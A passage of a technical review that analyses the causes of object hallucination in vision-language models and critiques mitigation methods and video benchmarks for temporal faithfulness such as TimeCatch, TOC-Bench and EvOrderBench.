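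Co-occurrence may not explain all of these hallucinations. Plausible objects often also look like something in the scene, so a model may mistake a batter's helmet for a cap. Some labels may also be wrong, because Khayatan and colleagues relied partly on a detection program and a vision-language model to confirm that an object was absent. If those tools miss a cap in the background, a correct "yes" counts as a hallucination, and this is more likely with a cap than with a statue.

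### Uncertain words

Zhou and colleagues measured uncertainty as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each word it generated. A word with a probability of 0.9 scores about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.1 scores about 2.3. In MiniGPT-4's descriptions of 200 MSCOCO images, most hallucinated objects had high scores and most real objects had low ones.

Uncertainty could cause hallucination through random sampling, but hallucinations remain common without it. Models often pick the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so an unlikely word sometimes gets through. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so any objects the model still invents come from the tokens it rated most likely. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, greedy decoding lowered CHAIR_s only from 26.8% to 25.1% for MiniGPT-4 and from 54.0% to 50.9% for LLaVA. The drop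 was large only for mPLUG-Owl, from 71.2% to 55.1%. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly small differences, with 53.0% under sampling and 51.6% under greedy decoding for LLaVA-1.5, and 25.2% and 24.8% for the newer Qwen3-VL.

Uncertainty looks more like a symptom of object hallucination than a cause. A model can give a word a low probability because that part of the image is unclear, or because several words would be correct, such as "sofa" and "couch". The second theorem in Zhou and colleagues' paper doesn't settle whether uncertainty is a cause, because it concerns which objects training should sample more often. It states that the average error is no higher when training concentrates on objects above an uncertainty threshold than when it samples all objects equally.

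### Late position and errors that build on each other

For the third factor, Zhou and colleagues used MiniGPT-4's descriptions of 200 images, in which people had marked the hallucinated objects. They divided the position of each object word by the length of the description, so that 0 marks the beginning and 1 the end. Most of the hallucinated objects appeared towards the end.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate as the model writes. Its description starts close to the image, but one mistake leads to the next. If it wrongly mentions a kitchen, for example, it may then add a fridge that isn't there. They don't prove this formally, but cite work on accumulating errors in time series. A simpler explanation is that a model may describe the large, obvious things first, so that only small, unclear or absent things are left to mention by the end. Hallucinations would then cluster near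 the end even if no mistake led to another.

In *DARE to Mitigate Hallucination*, Lee, Lee and Park (2026) examined how an error affects a model's later predictions. They gave models finished captions that contained hallucinations and recorded the predictions at each position, a procedure known as teacher forcing. The truthful word usually still ranked among the five most likely candidates, so the wrong text had not erased the information from the image. This fits a weaker form of the accumulation account, in which earlier errors only have to change the order of candidates with similar probabilities.

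Being in the top five is a weak test, though, and a model's predictions on supplied text (teacher forcing) may differ from those it makes when writing its own. Lee and colleagues found evidence of this when they tested a method that finds the internal directions separating hallucinated from truthful captions under teacher forcing and removes them from the model's weights. During free generation, the gap between the hallucinated word and the truthful one hardly changed in most cases, so the model kept choosing the wrong word.

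Zhou and colleagues tested all three factors by training a second model to rewrite captions. In its training examples, they added objects that commonly co-occur and put placeholders in place of objects that were uncertain or mentioned late in the caption. The rewriting lowered CHAIR_s for MiniGPT-4 from 26.8% to 19.7%. CHAIR_s was 22.6% without the co-occurrence examples, 21.2% without the placeholders for uncertain objects, and 22.3% without those for late objects. Each factor thus helps a little in finding errors. Since the second model rewrites captions after they are complete, the experiment provides little evidence about why the first model made those errors.

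### Detail lost in the vision encoder

If the encoder doesn't preserve an object, the language model has to guess. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, tested this by attaching different encoders to the same small text generator. Two of the encoders were almost the same size, with 84 and 82 million parameters, but one cut the image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and the other into patches of 16 by 16. The smaller patches give four times as many vectors for the same picture, and they lowered CHAIR_i from 10.3% to 8.1% on MSCOCO and from 34.7% to 30.3% on images of objects outside the MSCOCO classes. An encoder with 290 million parameters and patches of 14 by 14 reached 6.4% and 24.2%, though its size may account for much of the improvement.

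This is stronger evidence of a cause than any of the correlations above, because so little else changed between the first two encoders. But it comes from small models that wrote short captions, and the models still made many errors even with the best encoder.

In current models, the encoder seems to matter less. Khayatan and colleagues argue that recognition is generally good enough, given the high scores for present and for random absent objects in the table above. Those scores probably overstate the encoder's ability. For the present object, the researchers picked the one most closely associated with the plausible absent object, such as the bat that goes with the cap, so a model could get it right by guessing from the type of scene. The scores also provide little evidence about objects so small that annotators and detection programs miss them.

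### Training that favours "yes"

Many training questions come from captions, which describe what is in a picture. If "yes" is nearly always the right answer during training, a model can learn to give it by default. As this explanation predicts, LLaVA-7B answers "yes" to almost every question on POPE.

A default to "yes" should show up even with random absent objects, where the scene offers no reason for that answer. Some models do show it. In the second set of images used by Khayatan and colleagues, whose candidate objects came from a detection program, Molmo accepted 23.5% of the random absent objects but missed only 2.3% of the present ones, while LLaVA-1.5 accepted 12.8% and missed 5.1%. Qwen2-VL leaned the other way in the first set, accepting 2.1% of the random absent objects and missing 7.5% of the present ones. So only some models have a preference for "yes". That preference also can't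 explain why plausible absent objects are harder than random ones, because a default answer would affect both alike.

The answers alone don't show that the training data caused the preference. Testing that would require training the same model on different shares of "yes" answers. Dai and colleagues ran a comparable test of a training reward, comparing captioning models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded similarity to human captions, as measured by the CIDEr score. For the model VinVL-Base, the CIDEr score on MSCOCO rose from 129.3 to 140.4. On images of unfamiliar objects, the share of captions with a hallucination rose from 21.2% to 32.1%. The reward apparently led the model to add details that human captions often contain. The effect was weaker in the larger OFA model. After the same training, its hallucination rate fell slightly on MSCOCO, from 8.9% to 8.1%, and rose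 slightly on unfamiliar objects, from 10.2% to 12.4%.

### Questions that assert something false

A question can introduce the false object. A model may invent a logo when asked which one is on the batter's cap, even if the picture shows no cap, because the question implies that there is one. In the last column of the table above, the best model, Qwen2.5-VL, rejected the false assumption only 64.8% of the time, and LLaVA-1.5 rejected it 6.3% of the time.

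When Khayatan and colleagues asked directly whether the same object was present, Qwen2.5-VL correctly said it was not in 81.5% of the images. Together with the scores above, this means that the model denied the object in one answer and treated it as present in another for at least 16.7% of the images. For LLaVA-1.5, the share is at least 48.3%. In those cases, the model could give the right answer from the same image, so a weak encoder is an unlikely explanation. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that the text of the question can be a stronger source of hallucination than co-occurrence.

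However, the two questions differ in more than the assumption. "No" is a normal answer to the direct question, while the question about a logo asks for a description, and instruction training teaches models to supply what the user requests. An open question about a random absent object, such as "What colour is the statue?", would help to separate these influences. If models pointed out that the statue was absent but accepted the cap, the expectation of a cap would matter as well as the wording. If they accepted both, the main problem would be a tendency to avoid contradicting the user.

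### Too little attention to the image

Inside the language model, information moves between tokens through attention. Each layer has several attention heads. To update a token, a head gives a weight to every token up to that point, with the weights adding up to one, and mixes information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. A common explanation of hallucination is that, for invented words, the heads put too little weight on the image and too much on text. Several earlier studies reported lower image attention for hallucinated objects than for real ones.

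Zohrabi and colleagues found that this result depends on whether one pools all word positions in the caption. They measured how strongly object words attended to the image in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 5,000 MSCOCO images, averaging over all heads in layers 5 to 18 and over the 20 image patches with the highest weights. Attention to the image fell as the caption went on, for both real and invented objects. At most positions, invented objects had at least as much image attention as real ones, but real objects had more when the researchers pooled all positions.

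Such a reversal is known as Simpson's paradox, and it arises here because real objects tend to come early in a caption and invented ones late. A made-up example shows how it works:

| Position in the caption | Real objects: attention | Real objects: share of mentions | Invented objects: attention | Invented objects: share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.20 | 80% | 0.22 | 20% |
| Late | 0.10 | 20% | 0.12 | 80% |
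| All positions | 0.18 | 100% | 0.14 | 100% |

In both halves of the caption, models give the image more attention when they name an invented object than when they name a real one. Averaged over the whole caption, they give it less, because most invented objects come in the half where attention to the image is low.

Repetition accounts for most of the remaining difference. The model attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than when it mentions the object again. Captions often return to real objects but usually mention invented ones only once, so at any given position an invented object is more likely to be a first mention. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions, attention to the image was almost the same for real and invented objects.

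Average attention is therefore a poor sign of which word in a caption is false, but it may help explain why late words are false more often. Attention to the image declines as the text grows longer. If this decline makes every late word less reliable, comparing words at the same position would hide the effect, because it removes the differences in attention that come with position. To test this, researchers have to raise attention to the image and check whether late words are false less often.

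PAI, a method from 2024, amplifies attention to the image tokens and subtracts the predictions that the model makes from text alone. Zohrabi and colleagues tested it on three models with beam search, which keeps several candidate captions during decoding. CHAIR_s fell from 52.0% to 33.5% for LLaVA-1.5, but rose from 44.2% to 48.0% for Shikra and barely changed for MiniGPT-4 (31.6% and 31.8%). If a lack of image attention were the general cause, the method should have helped all three. Even for LLaVA-1.5, the benefit could have come from the subtraction rather than the added attention.

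Where individual heads attend may matter more than the total attention across heads. Zohrabi and colleagues built a detector that estimates how likely each object word is to be false, using the word's position and repetition, the model's confidence and the attention of each head in each layer. They used it to clean up LLaVA-1.5's captions in three ways, which gave an average CHAIR_s of 19.4%. The average rose to 22.0% when they left out the attention of individual heads, and to 36.1% when they left out position and repetition. Individual heads thus add some information about which words are false, but much less than position and repetition, which can be read from the caption alone.

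In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Region-Aware Attention Recalibration*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) trace hallucination to a few attention heads that drift to the background while most heads in the same layer stay on the relevant object. For each patch, they take the median of the heads' scores and use it to pull deviating heads back towards the majority. They report that CHAIR_s for LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 53.0% to 20.4%. This result can't show whether the improvement comes from where the heads attend or from how much attention the image gets overall, because the correction only ever adds to the scores of image patches and so also raises the image's total share of attention.

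### Which tokens drive the choice of a word

A token with a large attention weight doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the output, since it may carry little information or later layers may not use it. Several studies from 2026 therefore try to measure the effect itself.

In *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) multiply each attention weight by its gradient to get a measure called saliency. The gradient measures how much a small change in the weight would change the training loss for a given word. In Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5, the text that the model had just written had high saliency for correct words and much lower saliency for hallucinated ones. In one caption of a room with striped wallpaper, the word "wallpaper" depended strongly on the preceding words, but the false word "blue" hardly did.

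This result fits poorly with the idea that earlier text leads to later errors, because the earlier text should then have a strong influence when the error occurs. It is also open to the objection that Zohrabi and colleagues raised about attention. Zhang and colleagues reject words using a saliency score averaged over all the words written so far. That score may fall simply because the text is getting longer, and hallucinated words tend to come late.

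Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, in *Taming the Phantom*, also use saliency but put the emphasis nearly opposite. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, hallucinations went along with a few text tokens, which they call phantom tokens, that influenced the processing of the image several times as much as the image tokens did. Cutting the phantom tokens' links to the image tokens changed one answer about the number of chairs from two to the correct three. The two findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues measure how much the written words influence the next word, while Ouyang and colleagues measure how much text influences the model's representation of the image. Together, the findings show that "too much reliance on text" is too vague to test.

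Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, define influence by intervention. The output of an attention head is a sum over tokens, so they can split it exactly into a part that comes from image tokens and a part that comes from text tokens. Switching off one part and leaving the rest of the network alone shows what that part contributes:

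effect of the image part = log-probability of the word with both parts − log-probability without the image part

The effect of the text part is calculated in the same way. Suppose a model is about to write "cat", and for one head the image part has an effect of −0.1 and the text part an effect of +0.4. Information from the image makes "cat" less likely, while information from the text makes it more likely. Cheng and colleagues regard this pattern as the hallmark of hallucination. They also compute the image part's share of the total effect, ignoring signs, which here is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 0.2. Switching off every part of every head for every word would take too long, so they estimate the effects from a single gradient.

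In heads where the two parts disagree and the image's share is small, they then weaken the text part and leave the image part untouched. They report fewer hallucinations on five benchmarks, with little loss in general ability. This is more direct evidence than any attention weight because it concerns the word the model chooses. They also explain that attention shares can mislead because the weights add up to one, so the image's share can rise only because competition from the text has weakened.

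The text and image parts are not fully separate, however, because by the middle layers text tokens have already taken in information from the image. The model wrote "sofa" partly because of the picture, so later words that attend to "sofa" receive some of that visual information through the text part. A strong text part therefore does not necessarily mean a strong language prior.

### Visual contrastive decoding and OPERA

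Two popular methods from 2024 each assume a cause of hallucination and try to remove that cause while the model generates text, so their results roughly test those assumptions.

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) assumes that the language prior is to blame. The model makes two predictions for each token, one with the original image and one with a copy distorted by noise. Whatever it still predicts from the noisy copy presumably comes from expectation, so the method subtracts it:

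adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the original image − α × score with the distorted image

The scores are the raw values the model turns into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the subtraction. The method considers only words that were already fairly likely given the original image, so that it doesn't promote nonsense.

Suppose "cat" scores 2.0 with the photograph of the dog and 1.9 with the distorted copy, while "book" scores 1.8 and 0.6. Without the correction, the model writes "cat". With α at 1, "cat" gets 4.0 − 1.9 = 2.1 and "book" gets 3.6 − 0.6 = 3.0, so the model writes "book". Now suppose the model scores "cat" highly because a cushion in the photograph looks like one. The distortion hides the cushion, and the score for "cat" with the distorted copy drops to 0.5. The adjusted score is 3.5, so the method makes the error worse. VCD should therefore help with hallucinations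 that come from expectation, but not from misperception.

VCD's gains are not reliably large, nor are they reliably largest for plausible absent objects. Both should be true if most hallucinations came from expectation. On an offline version of POPE, Ouyang and colleagues found that VCD improved LLaVA-1.5's F1 score by 3.8 points on random absent objects but by only 1.7 on adversarial (plausible) ones. For Qwen-VL, the gains were 4.0 and 2.9 points. Only Qwen2.5-VL gained slightly more on adversarial objects (3.6 points) than on random ones (3.2). The size of the overall gain is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues list an F1 of 85.3% for LLaVA-1.5 with VCD and 85.4% without it.

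The effect on long captions is even smaller. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' CHAIR results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with their own methods in the last two rows.

| Method | CHAIR_s (%) | CHAIR_i (%) | Coverage (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search alone | 51.0 | 15.2 | 75.2 | 102.2 |
| VCD | 51.0 | 14.9 | 77.2 | 101.9 |
| OPERA | 47.0 | 14.6 | 78.5 | 95.3 |
| Stronger attention to recent words | 38.4 | 11.2 | 75.4 | 98.2 |
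| The same, plus rejection of low-saliency words | 35.6 | 8.2 | 75.4 | 98.2 |

VCD left CHAIR_s unchanged, which is evidence against the simple idea that one can measure the language prior by distorting the picture and then subtract it. The prior may still play a role, because distortion may be a poor way to isolate it. A distorted image can still show the outline of a room, and distortion changes what the model can detect in the image as well as how much it relies on the prior.

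OPERA is based on the hypothesis that the model relies too heavily on a few earlier tokens. In long captions, many consecutive words sometimes attend mostly to a single token that carries little meaning of its own, such as a full stop. Under this hypothesis, the token serves as a summary of the text so far, and the model continues from that summary and neglects the image. During beam search, OPERA checks the attention between recent words for this pattern and lowers the score of candidates that show it. If the pattern persists, it goes back to the summary token and chooses a different continuation.

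The gains are modest. In the table, CHAIR_s falls by four points, but the error rate per object hardly changes, and the captions are about 7% shorter, which may explain part of the difference. Zohrabi and colleagues list larger drops, from 52.0% to 44.6% for LLaVA-1.5, from 44.2% to 36.2% for Shikra and from 31.6% to 26.2% for MiniGPT-4. They took the OPERA figures from earlier publications but ran the baselines themselves, so the comparison is less exact than one within a single experiment. In both sets of results, most of the captions that contained a hallucination without OPERA probably still contain one with it, so over-reliance on summary tokens can be at most one cause among several.

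Zhang and colleagues' method does almost the opposite of OPERA. It strengthens the model's attention to the words it has just written, and it reduces hallucinations more than OPERA does. Both methods could help, because OPERA discourages dependence on a single token, while Zhang and colleagues' method strengthens attention to a whole window of recent tokens. But since two seemingly opposite changes both reduce hallucinations, the improvement from either one is weak evidence for the theory behind it.

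In another experiment, Zohrabi and colleagues left the model's predictions unchanged. The model writes five continuations of up to 20 tokens each, their detector picks the one with the fewest suspected hallucinations, and the process repeats. Compared with ordinary beam search, this lowered CHAIR_s from 52.0% to 25.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 25.8% to 15.6% for Qwen3-VL, with slightly better F1 scores. The models could therefore already produce more faithful captions readily. Together with Lee and colleagues' finding that the truthful word usually stays near the top of the model's ranking, this suggests that in many hallucinations the model only narrowly favors an expected word over one the image supports, but it doesn't explain why.

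### Reasoning before the answer

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This could make hallucination worse, because attention to the image declines as the text grows. An early mistake in the reasoning may also carry over into the answer. But reasoning also lets the model list what it detects in the image and check for contradictions.

The evidence on whether reasoning reduces hallucination is mixed. Qwen3-VL-8B's higher hallucination rate on UniHall suggests that reasoning may make the problem worse, but a comparison of two different models can't isolate the effect of reasoning. In a more controlled test, Zhou and colleagues compared six models from 2023 with and without a much shorter form of reasoning, in which each model listed the main objects in an image before describing it. CHAIR_s fell for five of them, for example from 54.0% to 47.6% for LLaVA and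 from 58.8% to 43.3% for LLaMA-Adapter. For MiniGPT-4, it rose from 26.8% to 31.6%. The error rate per object also rose for MMGPT, from 11.0% to 17.5%, even though fewer of its captions contained an error. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to mistakes in the list, which the description then repeats.

A short list of objects is very different from the thousands of tokens that a current model may write before it answers. A proper test of the effect of length would give one model the same questions with different limits on how long it can reason. Simply comparing its long and short answers would be misleading, because models tend to reason longer about harder questions, on which they would make more mistakes anyway.

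## Measuring faithfulness to the order of events in a video

A model can answer many questions about a video correctly without using the order of the frames. Common knowledge is enough to answer whether a woman opened a door before she walked through it, and a single frame is enough for some other questions. In *MESH*, Yang, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions about actions, once with a single frame from the middle of the action and once with 32 frames. LLaVA-Video-7B scored 60.1% with one frame and 82.3% with 32, while guessing would give 25%. A score of 60% on such questions is therefore not evidence that a model follows events over time.

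A test can measure whether a model follows the order of events in a video only if the model can't get the answer from a single frame, the wording of the question or common knowledge.

### Reversed videos and paired questions

Suppose a clip begins with a closed door and ends with an open one, and the question is "Does the door open or close?" If the clip is played backwards, the door closes. Both versions have the same frames and the same question, and doors open about as often as they close, so only the order of the frames can show which answer is right.

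A model that ignores the order gives the same answer for both versions of a clip, so it is right exactly once. If each answer is scored separately, this model gets 50%, the same as a model that flips a coin each time. If a model has to answer both versions correctly to earn a point, the coin-flipper scores 25% (0.5 × 0.5) and the model that ignores the order scores zero. Scoring by pairs also distinguishes between better models, because a model with 75% accuracy on single answers could get both versions right for anything from half to three quarters of the clips.

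Reversed videos do not work as a test for every event. When a video of someone cracking an egg runs backwards, the shell closes up again, and a model may treat the clip as a trick or describe what normally happens. Doors opening, lifts rising and people sitting down are safer choices because they also look normal in reverse.

According to *VidHalluc* (Li, Im and Fazli, 2024), HallusionBench includes a test of this kind, with questions about whether the events in the original caption still match a four-frame clip after it is reversed.

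For their own questions about actions, Li and colleagues paired different videos instead. They looked for clips that were rated very similar by an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions, but different by one trained on pictures alone. Each pair shows two different actions, and the model has to answer "Is the prominent action in the video …?" with "yes" for one clip and "no" for the other. Humans got both questions right for 95.1% of pairs and GPT-4o for 81.2%. Video-ChatGPT managed only 9.5%, well below chance. That fits the bias towards "yes" that also distorts POPE, because a model that always answers "yes" never gets a pair right.

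LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B scored 77.6% when choosing the action from four options but only 26.6% on the yes-or-no pairs. The stricter scoring explains only part of this drop, because a model that answered each yes-or-no question independently with 77.6% accuracy would get about 60% of the pairs right. Li and colleagues suggest that the options help because they let the model compare similar actions. These pairs test which action a clip shows, and one frame may be enough to identify it.

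### Putting events in order

Yang and colleagues built a small set of ordering questions from television episodes in which annotators had marked the start and end of each action. They chose videos with three non-overlapping actions, such as a woman knocking on a door and then putting her hand in her purse, and a man holding up a fork. The model receives 64 evenly spaced frames and picks one of four possible orders. Of the six small open models they tested, LLaVA-Video-7B did best with 51.5%, and Qwen2-VL-2B did worst with 19.8%, less than the 25% expected from guessing. There is no human score for comparison.

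Most of MESH concerns objects, people and actions, but one part relates to temporal coherence. Yang and colleagues joined four or five short clips into one video and tested whether models could match people with actions. LLaVA-Video-7B scored 95.5% when the false descriptions used actions from other videos, but only 60.6% when they gave one person's action to another person in the same video. A model makes this second kind of error when it merges the two women in the kitchen.

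Each of the 600 ordering questions in VidHalluc uses two consecutive clips from one recording, joined in their original order. The model has to put two actions in order, such as cleaning a sink and putting down a bottle. Humans scored 90.2%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 83.8% and GPT-4o 82.0%. The best open model, VILA1.5, scored 63.3%, and the other seven scored below 50%.

These models date from 2024 or earlier. Li and colleagues found that in nearly half of the wrong answers, the model had detected only one action in the whole video. The prompt asks for only one action in that case, so these answers omit an action rather than state the wrong order. A score below 50% therefore does not mean that the models usually reversed the order.

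Neither set of ordering questions has a reversed version, so a model may be able to answer some of them from common knowledge. People usually lift a cup before they put it down, and a model that relies on that order will often be right about an unedited recording. VidHalluc guards against this better in its 445 questions about scene changes, for which Li and colleagues joined pairs of clips in both possible orders. A model has to detect whether the scene changes and describe the change, such as from a hallway to a bedroom. GPT-4o scored 71.6 out of 100 on this task, and humans scored 87.4.

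### Detecting swapped frames

*What's the Catch?* (Hradil and Sánchez Villegas, 2026) introduces TimeCatch, a benchmark that tests order without asking about particular events. A model receives four to eight frames and has to detect whether two neighbouring ones have been swapped. For a door opening, the frames might show it closed, half open, slightly open and fully open, with the middle two swapped. Each frame looks normal, and swapping doesn't add or remove any frames, so the answer depends only on their order.

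The 6,889 sequences come from 3D animations of colliding objects, similar 2D animations, recordings from cars and videos of competitive diving. As a control, Hradil and Sánchez Villegas replaced one frame with random noise, which a model can notice without comparing frames. They tested five small open models, and Qwen3-VL-8B did best overall. Its accuracy was 93.3% to 99.6% for noise, depending on the source, and 51.9% to 57.4% for swaps, where guessing gives 50%.

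The models did better on a second task, in which they were told that there was a swap and had to locate it. Qwen3-VL-8B found the right place in 25% to 43% of the sequences, well above chance, but it strongly tended to choose the second position wherever the swap was.

For the human scores, 24 participants judged a sample of 72 sequences from each source. They detected swaps with 75.0% to 91.7% accuracy and located them with 83.3% to 88.9% accuracy. Hradil and Sánchez Villegas call this "near-ceiling", which overstates the lower scores. Participants could flip back and forth between images, which makes a swap easier to spot.

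Rewording the instructions made little difference to how well Qwen3-VL-8B detected swaps, but removing the scene description sometimes helped. In the main experiment, each sequence came with a short description of the scene, such as the type of dive. Without it, the model's accuracy rose by 17.2 points on diving, to 74.6%, and by 7 points on the 3D animations, to 58.9%, but fell by one point on driving. The human participants also had the descriptions, and they did well. The descriptions may have distracted the model on some sources, but a large gap to human performance remains in most cases without them.

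TimeCatch scores are also not very informative for a model that has trained on the task. Training Qwen3-VL-2B to detect swaps in the 3D animations raised its accuracy on new animations of the same kind from 49.6% to 96.5%, but the trained model reached 68.1% on diving and only 52.7% on driving. The experiment does show that small models can learn the task, at least within one kind of video. The study covers only open models, so it is unknown how well the leading closed ones detect swaps.

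### Following one object through a video

*TOC-Bench* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can keep track of an object that disappears behind something, leaves the picture or comes back. A program traced objects frame by frame, and fixed rules turned the traces into timelines of events. Chen and colleagues generated 45,527 questions from these timelines.

They then tested whether Qwen3-VL-8B could answer the questions without the video, from single frames, or with the frames in shuffled order. They discarded the 60.7% of questions that it could answer in at least one of these ways. Apparently, most automatically written questions about time do not require a model to follow the video. People then checked 3,000 of the remaining questions and kept 2,323, which cover 1,951 videos averaging 29 seconds.

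Some questions concern subjects or events that are not in the video. For the kitchen clip, examples might be "When does the man leave the room?" or "When does the woman in the red coat drop the bowl?" A model has to reject the false assumption, as it does with the baseball cap missing from a photograph.

Chen and colleagues tested 23 models, most of them with 32 frames per video. The table shows the overall results and the results for some of the separate skills.

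| Skill | Guessing (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) | Best model (%) | Humans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 30.4 | 47.1 | 47.1 (GPT-5.5) | 89.3 |
| Counting repeated events | 25.0 | 18.3 | 33.7 (VideoLLaMA3-7B) | 84.0 |
| Putting events in order | 10.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 (GPT-5.5) | 80.0 |
| Comparing the timing of two objects | 50.0 | 63.1 | 63.6 (Kimi K2.6) | 87.2 |
| Rejecting nonexistent subjects and events | 25.0 | 42.8 | 53.8 (Grok 4.3) | 89.5 |
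| Recognising an object that returns | 50.0 | 91.3 | 100 (several) | 100 |

Models fail most clearly at counting repeated events. A version of LLaVA-OneVision given only one frame scored 28.3%, ten points more than GPT-5.5 with 32 frames. No model can count repeated events from one frame, so the counting scores mostly reflect which number a model tends to guess. Models also struggle with the order of events, but GPT-5.5 scores clearly above chance.

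The high scores for recognising a returning object are misleading. They are all consistent with a set of only 23 questions. Five small open models got every question right, Video-ChatGPT got every one wrong, and the model given a single frame scored 87.0%. This pattern suggests that nearly all of the questions have the same correct answer, so they give almost no information about whether a model keeps track of an object's identity.

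The filter also affects the comparison between models. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 25.2% overall, which is worse than random guessing. Filtering had already removed questions that this model guessed correctly, leaving those it guessed wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining questions may be especially hard for Qwen models.

Part of the gap between models and humans may come from frame sampling. People watched the video, but a model given 32 frames from a 29-second clip gets about one frame every 0.9 seconds and can miss a brief disappearance.

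### Whether the frames show the order at all

A model can make a false claim about order either because it gets the order wrong when the frames establish it, or because it answers even though the frames leave the order open. Most tests can't distinguish these two errors. In VidHalluc, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro received 16 frames per video, which is one every two and a half seconds for a video of average length in the ordering questions.

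Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvOrderBench*, separate the two cases by keeping the recording and the question fixed and changing only the frames. In one recording, a person opens a notebook and then turns on a lamp. The model has to answer which happened first, or that it is unclear. It gets this question with four different selections of frames:

| Frames | What they show | Correct answer |
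|---|---|---|
| 4: first, last and two from the middle | the notebook opens, then the lamp comes on | notebook first |
| 4: two near each end | both unchanged, then both changed | unclear |
| 6: two near each end and two from the middle | the notebook opens, then the lamp comes on | notebook first |
| 6: three near each end | both unchanged, then both changed | unclear |

Selections with different answers have the same number of frames, so a model can't use the length of the input as a clue. Without reasoning, Qwen3-VL-32B answered correctly when the middle frames were included, but answered that the lamp came first when they were missing.

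To count as evidence of an action, the frames must show the action itself or a change that only this action could produce, such as a lamp that is off in one frame and lit in a later one. A lamp that is lit from the first frame does not count, because someone may have turned it on before the segment began. The order of two actions is established only if one is complete before the other starts. If an order only seems likely from the final state, such as one object lying on top of another, it counts as "unclear".

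The benchmark has 579 such sets, mostly of hands moving, opening or switching on everyday objects. Of the 2,316 selections of frames, 1,189 establish the order of the two actions. Of the others, 277 show neither action, 240 show only one, and 610 show both but not their order. Anthropic's Claude, which was not among the tested models, drafted the questions and labels, and at least two people checked each one. Two people independently labeled a sample of 32 sets without seeing the drafts, and they agreed on 125 of the 128 selections.

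Each model answers every question twice, with the letters A and B swapped between the two actions, so favoring one letter gives no advantage. The prompt instructs the model not to assume that either action happened and to answer "unclear" unless the images establish the order. A model that always answers "unclear" gets 48.7% of all questions right, which is a higher score than six of the open models achieve. Feng and colleagues therefore also report how often a model gets all eight answers in a set right. Always answering "unclear" does so for only 1.2% of sets.

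| Model | Order shown: correct (%) | Neither action shown: "unclear" (%) | One action shown: "unclear" (%) | Both shown, order open: "unclear" (%) | All eight answers right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.7 | 99.5 | 96.2 | 96.1 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8 | 98.2 | 91.5 | 88.1 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.0 | 99.8 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 95.0 | 91.5 | 81.7 | 80.2 | 67.5 |
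| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 77.0 | 91.0 | 50.8 | 67.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, without reasoning | 88.6 | 74.4 | 6.5 | 24.4 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 56.6 | 86.8 | 64.8 | 61.2 | 20.0 |
| MiniCPM-V4.7 | 93.9 | 50.0 | 1.5 | 16.6 | 19.3 |

MiniCPM-V4.7's results show why a test needs both frames that establish the order of events and frames that don't. When the frames establish the order, the model does slightly better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the two would score about equally on an ordinary ordering test. When the frames show only one of the actions, 98.5% of its responses either name an order anyway or give no valid answer. Gemma 4 has the opposite weakness and often answers "unclear" even when the order is plain.

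Most open models correctly answer "unclear" when the frames show neither action, but many give an order for the two actions when the frames show only one. To confirm this, Feng and colleagues made 1,053 more selections of frames for 400 of the sets to compare no visible action with one visible action in the same recording. Showing one action instead of none lowered the share of correct "unclear" answers by 19 to 75 percentage points for every open model except one, which almost never gave that answer anyway. The drop was only 4 to 9 points for the closed models.

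Failing to notice the missing action does not fully explain this error. In a separate question, the researchers asked models whether the frames established each action. Five of the six models without reasoning still ordered the two actions in 69% to 100% of the cases where they had correctly identified that only one was shown.

The unsupported answers are better than random. Feng and colleagues examined cases in which a model chose the same action whichever letter labelled it, which rules out a preference for one letter. Depending on the model, 58% to 84% of these choices matched the true order. The action descriptions alone can't explain this, because no model did clearly better or worse than chance without the images. The frames must therefore contain clues that favour the right order without proving it, and a test that forces a choice would count these guesses as temporal understanding.

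EvOrderBench also provides a cleaner comparison of reasoning than those for still images, because two of its models can answer with or without it. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy from 77.0% to 95.0% when the frames showed the order of events and from 69.5% to 83.3% when they did not. MiMo-VL-7B-RL's accuracy when the frames did not show the order doubled from 40.9% to 81.7%. Since both kinds of accuracy rose, reasoning did more than make the models cautious. By contrast, a more insistent prompt got Gemma 4 to recognise 94.5% of the cases where the frames did not show the order, but cut its accuracy to 18.8% when they did.

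Reasoning also introduces errors. In some selections, the first action is over before the first frame, so only its result is visible. Reasoning models often inferred from the result that this action came first, although the question concerns only what happens within the segment. The open models with reasoning correctly answered "unclear" in 11% to 57% of these cases, compared with 80% to 94% for the closed models.

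Feng and colleagues selected the frames in their benchmark to control what each input shows, so the results don't indicate how often ordinary sampling leaves the order of events undetermined. They also report no human score. The closed models' high scores do not contradict TOC-Bench, where GPT-5.5 answered only a quarter of the ordering questions correctly. The models in EvOrderBench are newer and have to order only two actions, and half of the inputs include frames picked to show the decisive moments.

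### Scoring free descriptions

In all these tests, the question already names the events. A model that describes a video freely must identify the events itself. *ARGUS* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2025) reports that video models hallucinate far more in such free descriptions than on multiple-choice questions.

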